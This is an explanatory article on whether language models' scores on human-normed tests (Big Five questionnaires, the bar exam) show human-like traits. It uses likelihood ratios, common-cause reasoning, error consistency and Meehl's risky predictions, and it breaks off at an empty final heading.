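# Comparing AI answers with human test norms: when similarity is evidence and when it misleads

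## How norms give meaning to test scores, and how a language model answers a test

A human-normed test is an exam, questionnaire or survey whose scores testers interpret by comparing them with the results of a sample of people, called the norm group. Schools, clinics and employers use such tests because a raw score rarely means much without other people's scores to compare it with. In the 2020s researchers began giving university admission exams, intelligence tests, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys to large language models and comparing the results with the same human norms. These models are computer systems that produce text by predicting how a text continues. Whether the comparison means the same for a model as for a person depends on where the norms come from and how the model arrives at its answers.

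Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 the Big Five Inventory, 44 statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The inventory covers extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. GPT-5 averaged 3.10 on extraversion over 20 runs. The researchers compared this with a human average of 3.18 from earlier work by Srivastava and colleagues. According to Macmillan's textbook graph based on Srivastava's data, *Average Big Five scores vary somewhat with age and sex*, the sample was 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60 who completed a version of the inventory online.

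GPT-5 and the average respondent get practically the same score, but this does not show that GPT-5 is about as outgoing as most people. A person who scores 3.1 has gone to some parties and avoided others, while GPT-5 has done neither. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) points out that many questionnaire statements, such as "I like to go to parties", presuppose a body or a will.

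The spreads of the model's and people's scores also aren't directly comparable, because they measure different kinds of variation. Sakai and colleagues reported a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of 0.37 for GPT-5 over 20 sittings and 0.90 for people, and took the smaller figure as a sign that the model has a stable personality score. But the model's figure measures variation between its own sittings, not differences between individuals. Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *A Turing Test*, had already made this point about their own comparison of ChatGPT with tens of thousands of people. A fair counterpart to the 0.37 would be the spread of one person's scores over repeated sittings.

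### How a test gets its norms

In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) explain that developers of a personality test begin with behaviour they want to describe, then propose one or more traits, unobserved properties that would account for it. Srivastava explains in *Measuring the Big Five Personality Factors*, a University of Oregon guide, that psychologists derived the Big Five traits from data through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding ratings that rise and fall together. People who call themselves talkative usually call themselves assertive too, so both words belong under extraversion. The original derivations relied heavily on American and Western European samples.

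The developers then write items (questions or statements) for a target population, such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89, and give them to a sample of that population. To the answers they fit a model that connects each item with the trait. In its simplest form it reads:

answer = baseline + loading × trait + error

The loading measures how strongly the trait shows in the answer. Sühr and colleagues give the example of the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should measure open-mindedness (also called openness). In a sample of 470 people, its loading was 0.60 on open-mindedness and 0.22 or lower on the other four traits. When answers and traits are on a standard scale, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, here 36 percent. Developers revise the set of items, collect new answers and refit the model until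 it fits the answers well. Both the choice of items and the final tables therefore depend on the people in the sample. The scores carry over to a different group only if measurement invariance holds, meaning that respondents with the same level of a trait answer alike whichever group they belong to.

Once the items are fixed, the developers or later users can publish norms. The most common are score norms, which give the mean, the standard deviation and the percentiles. A percentile is the share of the norm group with a lower score. *Sample Size Requirements for Traditional and Regression Based Norms* gives the example of an eight-year-old boy who makes 15 correct substitutions in 60 seconds on a test of processing speed. It is hard to interpret his score without knowing how his peers did. Of those peers, 22 percent scored lower, which puts him within normal limits. Because scores often differ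 by age, sex or education, publishers tend to provide separate tables for different groups. In *Open-Source Personality Trait Norms for the United Kingdom and Ireland*, Twomey and Johnson (2022) used the answers of 18,591 people to compute separate personality norms for three age groups.

A cut-off is a score at which the tester changes the label, from "average" to "high" or from "healthy" to "possible disorder". The International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a free collection of questionnaire items, suggests calling scores within half a standard deviation of the mean average. If scores follow a bell curve, about 38 percent of people are then average, 31 percent low and 31 percent high. These labels are a convenience for giving feedback, and IPIP warns against using them to sort people into types. Cut-offs matter more in clinical work, and an old norm group can put them in the wrong place.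 The paper *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)*, about a clinical questionnaire of 344 items, argues that the questionnaire's American norms are so out of date that clinicians who still use them risk misdiagnosing people.

A frequency table lists the answers people gave to a single test item and the share of respondents who gave each. In a word-association test, where respondents name the first word that comes to mind, the entry for the word "table" might show that 60 percent said "chair" and 1 percent said "leg" (the figures are invented). A tester can see from this whether an answer is common or rare, but the frequency table alone does not show where a respondent stands on a trait.

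### From a score to a position

Subtracting the norm group's mean from a score and dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the score's distance from the mean in standard deviations. If the group has a mean of 3.2 and a standard deviation of 0.6, a respondent who scores 4.1 is 0.9 points above the mean, which is 1.5 standard deviations. On a bell curve, about 93 percent of people score below that point, so the respondent is at about the 93rd percentile. If the standard deviation were 0.9, the same score would be only one standard deviation above the mean, or at about the 84th percentile.

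The same arithmetic, applied to all five of GPT-5's scores from Sakai and colleagues, gives the following positions.

| Trait | GPT-5 mean | Human mean | Human standard deviation | GPT-5's distance from the human mean, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.69 | 3.98 | 0.66 | +1.1 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.69 | 3.55 | 0.73 | +1.6 |
| Extraversion | 3.10 | 3.18 | 0.90 | −0.1 |
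| Agreeableness | 4.27 | 3.66 | 0.72 | +0.8 |
| Neuroticism | 2.11 | 3.04 | 0.88 | −1.1 |

The model scores close to the human average only on extraversion. Its conscientiousness score would fall around the 94th percentile if human scores followed a bell curve, but that is a rough approximation near the top of a five-point scale. Researchers who have the individual human scores can instead count how many fall below the model's. Mei and colleagues did this with 19,719 people and found that ChatGPT-4 scored above 53.4 percent of them on extraversion.

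A position in the norm group is only as reliable as the score it is based on. Reliability is the consistency of a score over repeated sittings or across the items of a scale. A common index, Cronbach's alpha, combines the number of items k with the average correlation between them r as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), so a scale of ten items with an average correlation of 0.3 has an alpha of 0.81.

Validity concerns what the score measures. Sühr and colleagues (2026) adopt a definition under which a test is valid for a property if the property exists and differences in it cause differences in the score. Researchers often also look for predictive validity, the degree to which a score predicts behaviour outside the test. The 20 similar runs of GPT-5 are evidence of reliability, but they do not show what the score measures.

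Most personality scales also mix forward-keyed items, where agreement indicates more of the trait, with reverse-keyed items, where agreement indicates less. In Meyer and colleagues' example from a neuroticism scale, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Before averaging, the scorer flips the reverse-keyed answers. On a five-point scale, this means subtracting them from 6, as Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) do in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. An anxious respondent who answers 5 to the first statement and 1 to the second thus gets a 5 on both. Mixing the two kinds of items helps testers detect response bias, a tendency to choose one end of the scale whatever the item says.

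### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. When a questionnaire item ends with a request for a number from 1 to 5, the answer is usually a single token, so that pick determines the item's score.

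A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of answer is. Suppose a model gives the options 1 to 5 probabilities of 2, 8, 50, 35 and 5 percent. At a temperature of 1, the program draws an answer using these probabilities. At other temperatures above zero, it first raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature and rescales the results to add up to one, so lower temperatures favour the most likely option. At 0.5, the probability of a 3 rises to about 65 percent and that of a 4 falls to about 32. At zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so every repetition yields a 3 and the recorded answers don't show that the model gave 4 a probability of 35 percent.

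According to Sakai and colleagues, GPT-5 has no meaningful temperature control, and its answers vary mainly with how much reasoning it does before it replies. They tried several temperatures on two older models and several levels of reasoning on GPT-5. These changes affected the spread of the scores but hardly moved the averages.

Training shapes the probabilities. A model first learns to continue text of all kinds. Developers then use instruction tuning, which is further training on requests and suitable replies, to turn it into an assistant that answers questions. At this stage, as Meyer and colleagues note, developers also deliberately give the model a character, and some publish detailed descriptions of the values and personality they want. GPT-5's high agreeableness may partly result from these choices.

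The wording of the request matters too. A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as a described person, for example "answer as if you are an introvert". Researchers use persona prompts partly because a model's answers may vary too little without them for statistical analysis. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), Llama 3.3 70B filled in a Big Five questionnaire as Tony Soprano and other television characters, and the scores fell within the range of 300,000 human respondents. This comparison is a sensible check on whether the portrayals are realistic, but it gives little information about Llama without a persona. Researchers must also decide whether to present each item in a fresh conversation or keep earlier items and answers in view, where they can influence the next answer.

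A researcher can record a model's answer in two main ways. The first is to read the probabilities of the answer options directly, which gives a whole response distribution (the spread of answers over the options) from a single run. The second is to let the model answer, repeat the question many times and count the answers. Reading probabilities is quick and exact, but *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) lists several problems with it. Companies may reveal only the most likely tokens (OpenAI's interface returned the top 20), so an unlikely option can be missing. One option may also begin with several different tokens, whose probabilities the researcher has to add up. And a model may open with "My answer is", in which case the first token doesn't show which option it chose. Repeated sampling avoids these problems but requires many more runs, and it only works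 if the temperature is above zero or the model's answers vary for some other reason. Software described in *QSTN* (2025) can also have the model write out a probability for each option, or let it answer freely and classify the answer in a second step.

Two studies of the same model can disagree because they recorded its answers differently. Ahnert and colleagues asked models to predict individual people's answers to political surveys, and presented the options as full text or with letters, in the original or reversed order. Among the larger models, agreement across these four formats was 0.27 when the researchers read first-token probabilities and 0.74 when they made the model choose one option, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

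### What the comparison is supposed to show

Researchers who compare a model's answers with human norms may be making any of three claims. The most demanding is that the model has the trait, as Sakai and colleagues claim when they write that the measured traits reliably characterise each model. This claim requires something in the model to produce the answers the way extraversion, for example, produces them in people.

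A test score can also be evidence that a model can do a task. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* reports that ChatGPT-4 scored 97 on a test of emotional awareness, in which respondents describe how they and another person would feel in a series of scenes. French men average 56.21 with a standard deviation of 9.70, so the model scored 4.2 standard deviations above their mean. We can accept that it describes feelings better than nearly everyone in the norm group without assuming that it feels anything. It is still unclear whether it would do as well on scenes that were not in its training data.

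The third claim is that the model predicts what people would say. Ahnert and colleagues state that they want to simulate human answers, not to evaluate the model. The model needs no personality for this, but its predictions must be accurate about more than the average. Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026), in *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, require simulated respondents to reproduce the variability of human scores and the relations between traits.

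*How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* tests prediction by comparing simulated Spanish respondents with real samples, but its discussion opens with the suggestion that GPT-4o has human-like personality traits. A good simulation would not establish that, just as a pollster can forecast an election correctly without sharing the voters' opinions. A human-like average is also not enough to make a good simulation. Twenty runs of GPT-5 come close to the human mean on extraversion, but their spread is 0.37, compared with 0.90 for people, so they would be a poor substitute for a sample of twenty people.

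## When a shared answer is evidence of a shared cause

A language model and a person may both answer "chair" when asked for the first word that comes to mind after "table". This could mean the model links words much as human memory does, but the answers could also match for other reasons.

An AI's answer can match the human norm by chance, and the format of the test affects how often this happens. Two respondents who tick a five-point scale at random agree on one item in five on average, and on a yes-or-no question they agree half the time. A match can also come from imitating human text. People often write about tables and chairs together, so a system that learned to continue their sentences will favour "chair" when prompted with "table", even if nothing in it resembles human memory. A third possibility is that the task has only one correct answer. A person, a pocket calculator and a language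 model all give 56 as the product of 7 and 8, and we can't learn from their agreement how each of them multiplies. The remaining explanation is that the model shares with people the trait or process that the test is meant to measure.

A model that imitates human text may also come to share the process that produced it, because continuing the text well may require learning something close to that process. But a researcher who claims this has happened needs evidence that simpler copying would be unlikely to produce.

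### Weighing two explanations

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability theory, determines how far an observation should shift our belief from one explanation to another. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = P(observation | explanation 1) / P(observation | explanation 2)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "if this explanation is true". Suppose we think the odds that a model shares some process with people are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent. We then observe an answer that is 20 times as probable if the model shares the process as if it doesn't. The odds become 5 to 1, or 83 percent. If the answer were equally probable either way, the ratio would be 1 and the odds wouldn't change, however human the answer looked.

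A diagnostic similarity is a match that is much more probable if two respondents share the property in question than if they do not. Discussions of human-like scores tend to leave out the second probability. GPT-5's average extraversion score was 3.10, against a human mean of 3.18. If human scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.90, only about 7 percent of people score that close to the mean, so a model with a level of extraversion drawn at random from the human distribution would have about a 7 percent chance of such a close match. A program that ticks the eight extraversion statements at random, averaged over 20 runs, would come equally close about 18 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.07 / 0.18, or roughly 0.4, so on its own the match favours random ticking over extraversion. This doesn't show that GPT-5 ticks at random, since its other four scores lie well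 away from the middle of the scale, but its closeness to the human mean on extraversion is no evidence that it has the trait.

Likelihood ratios from separate answers can be multiplied only if the answers are independent under each of the two explanations. Ten independent matches with a ratio of 2 each give a combined ratio of 1,024, which is strong evidence even though each match is weak evidence alone. Matches are not independent if the test statements are near-paraphrases of each other, or if the answers all come from a single habit, such as agreeing with everything. In the extreme case, ten such matches provide only as much evidence as one.

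### Coincidence and common cause

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated this kind of reasoning as a general principle in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó quotes the principle in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." In Reichenbach's example, when both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse, even though both bulbs could have burned out at the same moment.

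To make this precise, let A and B be two events, neither of which causes the other. If they were independent, the probability of both would be the product of their separate probabilities. If they occur together more often than that, Reichenbach's principle calls for an earlier event C that makes each of them more probable and accounts for the surplus, in the sense that

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

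In this case, philosophers say that C "screens off" A from B. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, illustrates this with two colour-blind brothers. On a simplified genetic model in which 8 percent of men are colour-blind, two unrelated men are both colour-blind in 0.64 percent of cases, and two brothers in about 4.3 percent. The common cause is a gene that the mother carries. Once we know that she carries it, each son has a one-half chance of being colour-blind, and the chance that both are is one quarter, the product of the two. Learning that one brother is colour-blind then doesn't change the probability that the other is.

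Salmon's most impressive example is the case for the existence of atoms. A physicist who watches smoke particles jitter in a gas can calculate the number of molecules in a standard quantity of it. Another physicist passes a current through a silver solution and divides the charge needed to deposit a standard quantity of silver, 96,487 coulombs, by the charge of one electron. Both arrive at about 6.02 × 10²³, known as Avogadro's number. Salmon argues that without a common cause, this agreement would be as miraculous as California harvesting as many grapes as Brazil harvests coffee beans. The agreement is strong evidence of a common cause because the number could have been almost anything and the two methods have little in common. Two personality scores that agree to within a tenth of a point on a scale from 1 to 5 are a much smaller coincidence.

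The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* notes that the principle does not appear to be universally valid and that philosophers disagree about when it holds. Bas van Fraassen showed that it conflicts with results in quantum mechanics. The philosopher Elliott Sober gave a more everyday counterexample, in which the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain are correlated because both rose over the centuries, but for unrelated reasons. Similarly, when a test's items become harder towards the end, two respondents can both make more mistakes there even if they find the items hard for different reasons.

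Similar results may have a common cause other than the one the researcher has in mind. Sühr and colleagues (2026) discuss an imaginary benchmark (a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems) whose makers say it measures general intelligence, because models that do well on it also do well on other benchmarks. This correlation suggests that the benchmarks have something in common, but that may just be the amount of computation used to train each model, which depends on the model's size and the quantity of its training data. Adding another correlated benchmark does not help to establish whether this amounts to intelligence in the human sense.

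### Useful and useless similarities

Biologists must choose between common and separate causes whenever two species share a feature. *Common Cause Explanation* (Sober, 1984) uses evolutionary theory as the model for a new version of the common cause principle, which identifies general conditions under which a common cause explains a match better than separate causes do. In later work on Darwin, Sober argues that similarities useful to any organism in the same circumstances are weak evidence of common ancestry, while useless ones are strong evidence. For example, sharks and dolphins both have torpedo-shaped bodies. This shape helps a fast swimmer whatever its ancestors looked like, so natural selection would probably have produced it twice. Humans, however, have a tailbone but no tail, which makes little sense unless they share tailed ancestors with monkeys.

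A little algebra shows why. Let p be the probability that a lineage ends up with a certain feature. If two species acquired it separately, the probability that both have it is p × p. If they inherited it unchanged from one ancestor, the probability is p. The likelihood ratio in favour of common ancestry is p / p², or 1/p. This ratio is 1.1 for a feature so useful that 90 percent of lineages would acquire it, and 100 for a useless feature that only 1 percent would acquire. Real features can change after species separate, which lowers the second figure, but the useless feature is still stronger evidence of common ancestry.

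If a model and a person both solve an equation, we learn that both can solve equations, which may be all an examiner wants to know. We learn hardly anything about whether they use the same method, because every method that works gives the same answer. An odd mistake that both make is more informative about whether their methods match.

Language models learn from text that people wrote, which complicates the inference. When a model makes a peculiar human error, that is strong evidence that the match is not due to chance or to a constraint on all competent respondents. It is much weaker evidence for a shared process over imitation, since a model trained on descriptions or many examples of the error would also be likely to reproduce it. Sober's argument thus helps to establish that the model's answers and ours have a common source, but that source may be human writing.

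### Two candidates with the same wrong answers

Examiners who suspect copying use the same reasoning and can quantify it. Suppose two candidates give the same wrong answer on each of ten items, and every item has one correct option and four wrong ones. If the wrong options are equally attractive and the candidates worked independently, they have a 1 in 4 chance of choosing the same option on an item that both got wrong. The chance of matching on all ten such items is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million.

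Wrong options are rarely equally attractive, though. Test writers build some of them from typical mistakes, such as forgetting a minus sign. Suppose that on each item one wrong option draws 70 percent of the errors and the other three draw 10 percent each. The chance of a match is then 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52 per item, and 0.52¹⁰ is about 0.0014 for all ten. Without any copying, ten matches are more than a thousand times as probable as they would be if the wrong options were equally attractive.

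An investigator can be even more exact by looking at which answers the candidates shared. In the table, we take the first candidate's ten errors as given and assume that a copier would reproduce all of them, so the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by the probability of ten matches without copying.

| Shared wrong answers | Chance of a match per item without copying | Chance of ten matches | Likelihood ratio for copying |
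|---|---|---|---|
| Four equally attractive wrong options | 0.25 | about 1 in 1,050,000 | about 1,050,000 |
| Uneven options, ignoring which answers they shared | 0.52 | about 0.0014 | about 690 |
| Uneven options, always the popular error | 0.70 | about 0.028 | about 35 |
| Uneven options, always one of the rare errors | 0.10 | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion |

Ten shared errors are thus overwhelming evidence if the errors are rare, but rather weak evidence if they are popular. To tell which errors are popular, the investigator needs a table of how often other candidates gave each answer, preferably candidates at the same level, because strong and weak candidates tend to choose different wrong options.

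Whether the evidence is sufficient also depends on the prior odds of copying. If the odds that a given candidate copied from a given neighbour are 1 to 1,000, a likelihood ratio of 1,050,000 raises them to about 1,050 to 1. A ratio of 690 raises them only to 0.69 to 1, a probability of about 41 percent, which is too low to support an accusation. How the investigator found the pair also matters. A hall with 200 candidates contains 19,900 pairs. If each pair had ten items that both got wrong, and the chance of ten matches was 0.0014, about 29 innocent pairs would match on all ten. A researcher who compares a model with people on hundreds of items and reports the most striking resemblance has the same problem as an investigator who searches the whole hall.

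A large ratio rules out only the explanation in the denominator. If the two candidates had the same teacher, who taught them the same mistakes, ten identical errors would be nearly as probable as if one had copied from the other. The errors therefore cannot distinguish copying from a shared teacher, however rare they are. The seating plan might help, because copying requires a view of the other candidate's paper. Similarly, a language model may answer as people do because it imitates human text or because it works as they do, and researchers need observations that the two explanations predict differently.

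### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

The copying calculation started from ten items that both candidates got wrong. That they went wrong on the same items is itself a kind of match, and it can be measured even when nobody recorded which wrong option they chose. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, propose a measure that they call error consistency. They count two respondents as agreeing on an item if both are right or both are wrong, and compare the observed share of agreements with the share expected from two independent respondents of the same accuracy. If the respondents are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

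expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Kappa is 0 if the respondents agree as often as chance predicts, negative if they agree less often, and 1 if they err on exactly the same items. The formula comes from Cohen's kappa, an older measure of agreement between human raters.

Two respondents who each answer 180 of 200 items correctly would be expected to agree on 82 percent of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they agree on 170 items, their observed agreement is 0.85, but kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. Each made 20 mistakes, and 5 of these were on the same items, compared with the 2 expected by chance. The 165 items both got right make up nearly all of their agreement but provide little evidence about whether they work in the same way.

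The more accurate two respondents are, the more often they agree by chance. On ordinary photographs, both the people and the image-recognition networks that Geirhos and colleagues studied were right about 96 percent of the time, and two unrelated respondents at that level agree on 92 percent of items. The researchers therefore also used harder pictures, including some that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories such as car, dog and chair. On the shape-and-texture pictures, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while a standard network, ResNet-50, had a kappa of only 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, did no better at 0.066. Its mistakes were much more like those of ResNet-50, with which it had a kappa of 0.711.

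The models are image classifiers from 2020 and earlier, so their figures cannot be carried over to current language models. The kappa for pairs of people is still useful beyond this study because it shows what to expect from respondents who presumably use similar methods. Some human errors are random lapses of attention, which two people will rarely share. A model with a kappa of 0.3 would have been about as consistent with people as they were with each other, although 0.3 looks low on a scale that ends at 1.

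A high kappa can also have a trivial cause. People make more mistakes when they tire, so if everyone sees the pictures in the same order, they will share errors near the end that have nothing to do with how they recognise objects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend shuffling the order for each participant. In Reichenbach's terms, this removes one common cause, which makes the remaining agreement easier to interpret.

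### Predictions that could have failed

All of these calculations depend on how probable a match would be if the favoured explanation were false. The psychologist Paul Meehl made this probability central to his criticism of psychology. In *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, Meehl (1978) adopts the philosopher Karl Popper's idea that a theory earns support by surviving tests that put it in "grave danger of refutation". Meehl imagines having a theory of the weather. If it predicts some rain next April, and some falls, nobody will be impressed. If it correctly predicts rain on exactly seven days, that might be luck. If it correctly predicts which seven days, we should begin to take it seriously, since there are more than two million ways to choose seven days out of thirty. If it also predicts the number of inches for each day correctly, it must have considerable merit.

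*Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) states this requirement as a condition on probability, that the predicted observation should be improbable "absent theory". That probability is the denominator of the likelihood ratio. Many psychological theories fail the condition because they predict only that one group will score higher than another, or that two measurements will correlate. *Appraising and Amending Theories* (Meehl, 1990) argues that nearly everything in psychology correlates with nearly everything else, a pattern it calls the "crud factor". On the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a clinical questionnaire, men and women differed significantly on all but 43 of 550 items in a sample of thousands. If some difference nearly always exists, a false theory that predicts only its direction will be right about half the time.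 A successful prediction of this kind has a likelihood ratio of 2 at best, and collecting more data makes it easier to obtain but no more informative.

In the same paper, Meehl builds on Salmon and says that a theory should predict what would otherwise be a "damn strange coincidence". He judges a prediction by the size of its error relative to the range of values one could reasonably have expected, rather than requiring perfect accuracy. Suppose one theory predicts that a correlation will be above zero, another predicts that it will be between 0.1 and 0.3, and the measured value is 0.4. Only the first theory passes, but the second arguably did better, because its prediction covered just a tenth of the possible range from −1 to 1 and missed by a twentieth of that range.

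Sühr and colleagues apply Meehl's standard to studies that give a language model a personality test and find that its average scores resemble human ones. They object that almost no result of such a study could count against the claim that the model has a personality. Researchers can call the model's personality human-like if its scores are close to the human mean, or different if they are far from it. GPT-5's results could be read both ways, as average extraversion and unusually high conscientiousness. No score between 1 and 5 would have led researchers to conclude that it has no personality. A riskier study would predict a pattern that the trait should produce but simple answering habits would not, such as agreement with one statement and disagreement with its opposite.

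Meehl points out that a prediction follows from a theory only when combined with auxiliary assumptions about the instruments and the conditions of the experiment, so a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of those assumptions is false. If a model contradicts itself on opposite statements, it may lack the trait, it may have misread a negation, or the researcher may have recorded its answers badly. A defender of the theory can always blame the auxiliary assumptions, but Meehl considers this reasonable only if the theory has "money in the bank", meaning a record of risky predictions that came true or nearly so. By that standard, matching averages have not yet given much support to the claim that language models have human personality traits.

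### When the probabilities are hard to state

The examiner can estimate how often innocent candidates match because thousands of them have sat similar exams. For a language model, a researcher would need to know how often a system without extraversion produces a given set of answers, but nobody has a sample of systems whose personalities are already known. That rate is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, so researchers who assume different rates can reach different conclusions from the same match. In the exam case, changing the assumed popularity of the wrong options reduced the likelihood ratio from about a million to 35.

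An experiment can sometimes show how probable a match would be without a shared process. Sühr and colleagues recall the early use of saliency maps, images that highlight the parts of a picture on which a network's decision supposedly depends. People took the maps' plausible appearance as a sign that they revealed what the network had learned. Other researchers then produced maps for networks with random weights, which had learned nothing, and these looked much the same. A plausible map was therefore nearly as probable from an untrained network as from a trained one. Researchers can run a similar control for questionnaires by giving one to a program that ticks at random or always picks the middle option, and checking how closely its scores resemble human ones. This does not cover every rival explanation, but it shows whether the simplest ones could account for the match. Where the numbers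 remain uncertain, it is better to report the likelihood ratio under several assumptions than to choose one. A match that favours a shared process under all of them is good evidence, even if its exact strength is unknown.

A harder problem is that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two methods for sorting a list. Mergesort splits the list in half, sorts the halves and merges them. Quicksort picks one element, moves the smaller elements to one side and the larger ones to the other, and repeats this on each side. Both return the same sorted list from the same numbers, so no amount of output can distinguish them, and the likelihood ratio is always exactly 1. Geirhos and colleagues therefore regard consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for concluding that two respondents use the same strategy.

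Behaviour can be evidence of what goes on inside a respondent. We have no direct view of other people's extraversion either, and judge it from what they say and do. But we start from better odds with people, because they have similar brains and upbringings and a long record of research connects their test answers with their conduct. Suppose an answer pattern is 20 times as likely from a respondent with the trait as from one without it. If the odds of the trait were already 9 to 1, as they might be for a person, they rise to 180 to 1. If they were 1 to 99, as a sceptic might put them for a language model, they rise to about 1 to 5. The sceptic should now consider the trait much more likely than before, but may still reasonably think that the model lacks it.

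Quicksort and Mergesort return the same sorted list, but their running times can differ. A simple version of Quicksort that always picks the first element as its pivot becomes very slow on a list that is already in order, while Mergesort does not. Someone could therefore tell the two programs apart by timing them on a few well-chosen lists, without reading the code. Researchers who compare language models with people also look for cases that would reveal a difference, for instance by rewording test items or checking whether a score predicts what the model does elsewhere.

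## Percentiles, cut-offs and the choice of comparison group

A score's percentile depends on the comparison group. The eight-year-old boy who scored higher than 22 percent of his peers on a test of processing speed would probably rank much higher among six-year-olds and near the bottom among adults. The tester uses his age to choose the table of norms. A language model has no age, schooling or nationality, so researchers have to decide which people to compare it with.

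### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score "around the top 10% of test takers". The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It has 200 multiple-choice questions and a set of essays, with each half worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 158 on the questions and 140 on the essays, for a total of 298, which is above the most common pass mark of 270.

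The organisation that writes the exam does not publish percentiles, and OpenAI's technical report did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a likely source in a draft paper by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. A footnote in that draft placed GPT-4 close to the 90th percentile on a chart from a recent sitting, and the Illinois chart for February 2019 gives about that result. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating the exam, and repeaters score much lower than first-timers. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July.

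Martínez therefore worked out GPT-4's percentile in other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (298) | Multiple choice (158) | Essays (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

For the last two rows no chart exists, so Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve. First-time candidates average 287.6 points, and New York's pass rate implies a standard deviation of roughly 35. GPT-4 is then 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the mean, which is the 62nd percentile. About 31 percent of first-timers score below 270 and fail. Of the 69 percent who pass, those who score below GPT-4 make up 62 − 31 = 31 percentage points, and 31/69 is 45 percent. (The paper's abstract gives 48, which is the figure for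 a score of 300 in its conversion table.)

The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their footnote was accurate as a reading of one chart, but OpenAI then wrote "test takers" without saying which ones, and most readers would take that to mean everyone who sits the exam. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends comparing GPT-4 with first-time candidates, or with those who passed if the percentile is supposed to show how it compares with lawyers. Even the last row does not show how GPT-4 ranks against lawyers at their work, because that work includes few multiple-choice questions. GPT-4's pass doesn't depend on the comparison group, because its score of 298 is above the pass mark of 270.

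Any uncertainty in a score carries over to its percentile. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, accuracy was 75.6 percent, almost the same as the original researchers' 75.7. But it fell to 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to answer the question and rose to 79.5 with a prompt that included worked examples. Among first-time candidates, those two scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The essay score is even less certain. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official scoring guide and no training as bar examiners, and they judged GPT-4's essays against sample answers from Maryland whose own scores are unknown. A few points matter a great deal because Martínez counts anyone with at least 135 on the essays as having passed that half, and GPT-4 scored 140.

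### Norms that age and norms that travel

Psychologists have long known that a norm group can be the wrong one to compare against. In 1984 the political scientist James Flynn showed that Americans' performance on intelligence tests had risen by almost 14 IQ points between 1932 and 1978, or about 3 points per decade. This rise is now called the Flynn effect. Publishers set the average of each new norm group to 100, so the rise only shows when people take an old test. At that rate, someone who scores 74 on 20-year-old norms would score about 68 on new ones, which is below the common threshold of about 70 for diagnosing intellectual disability.

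Norms from one country can also mislead when testers use them in another. Harrison and colleagues (2014) scored the intelligence tests of 432 Canadian students with both American and Canadian norms. The same answers received systematically lower scores under the Canadian norms. If choosing between the norms of two neighbouring countries can change a student's score, we should expect the choice of human sample to matter for a model, which belongs to neither population.

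### Distances from the human mean

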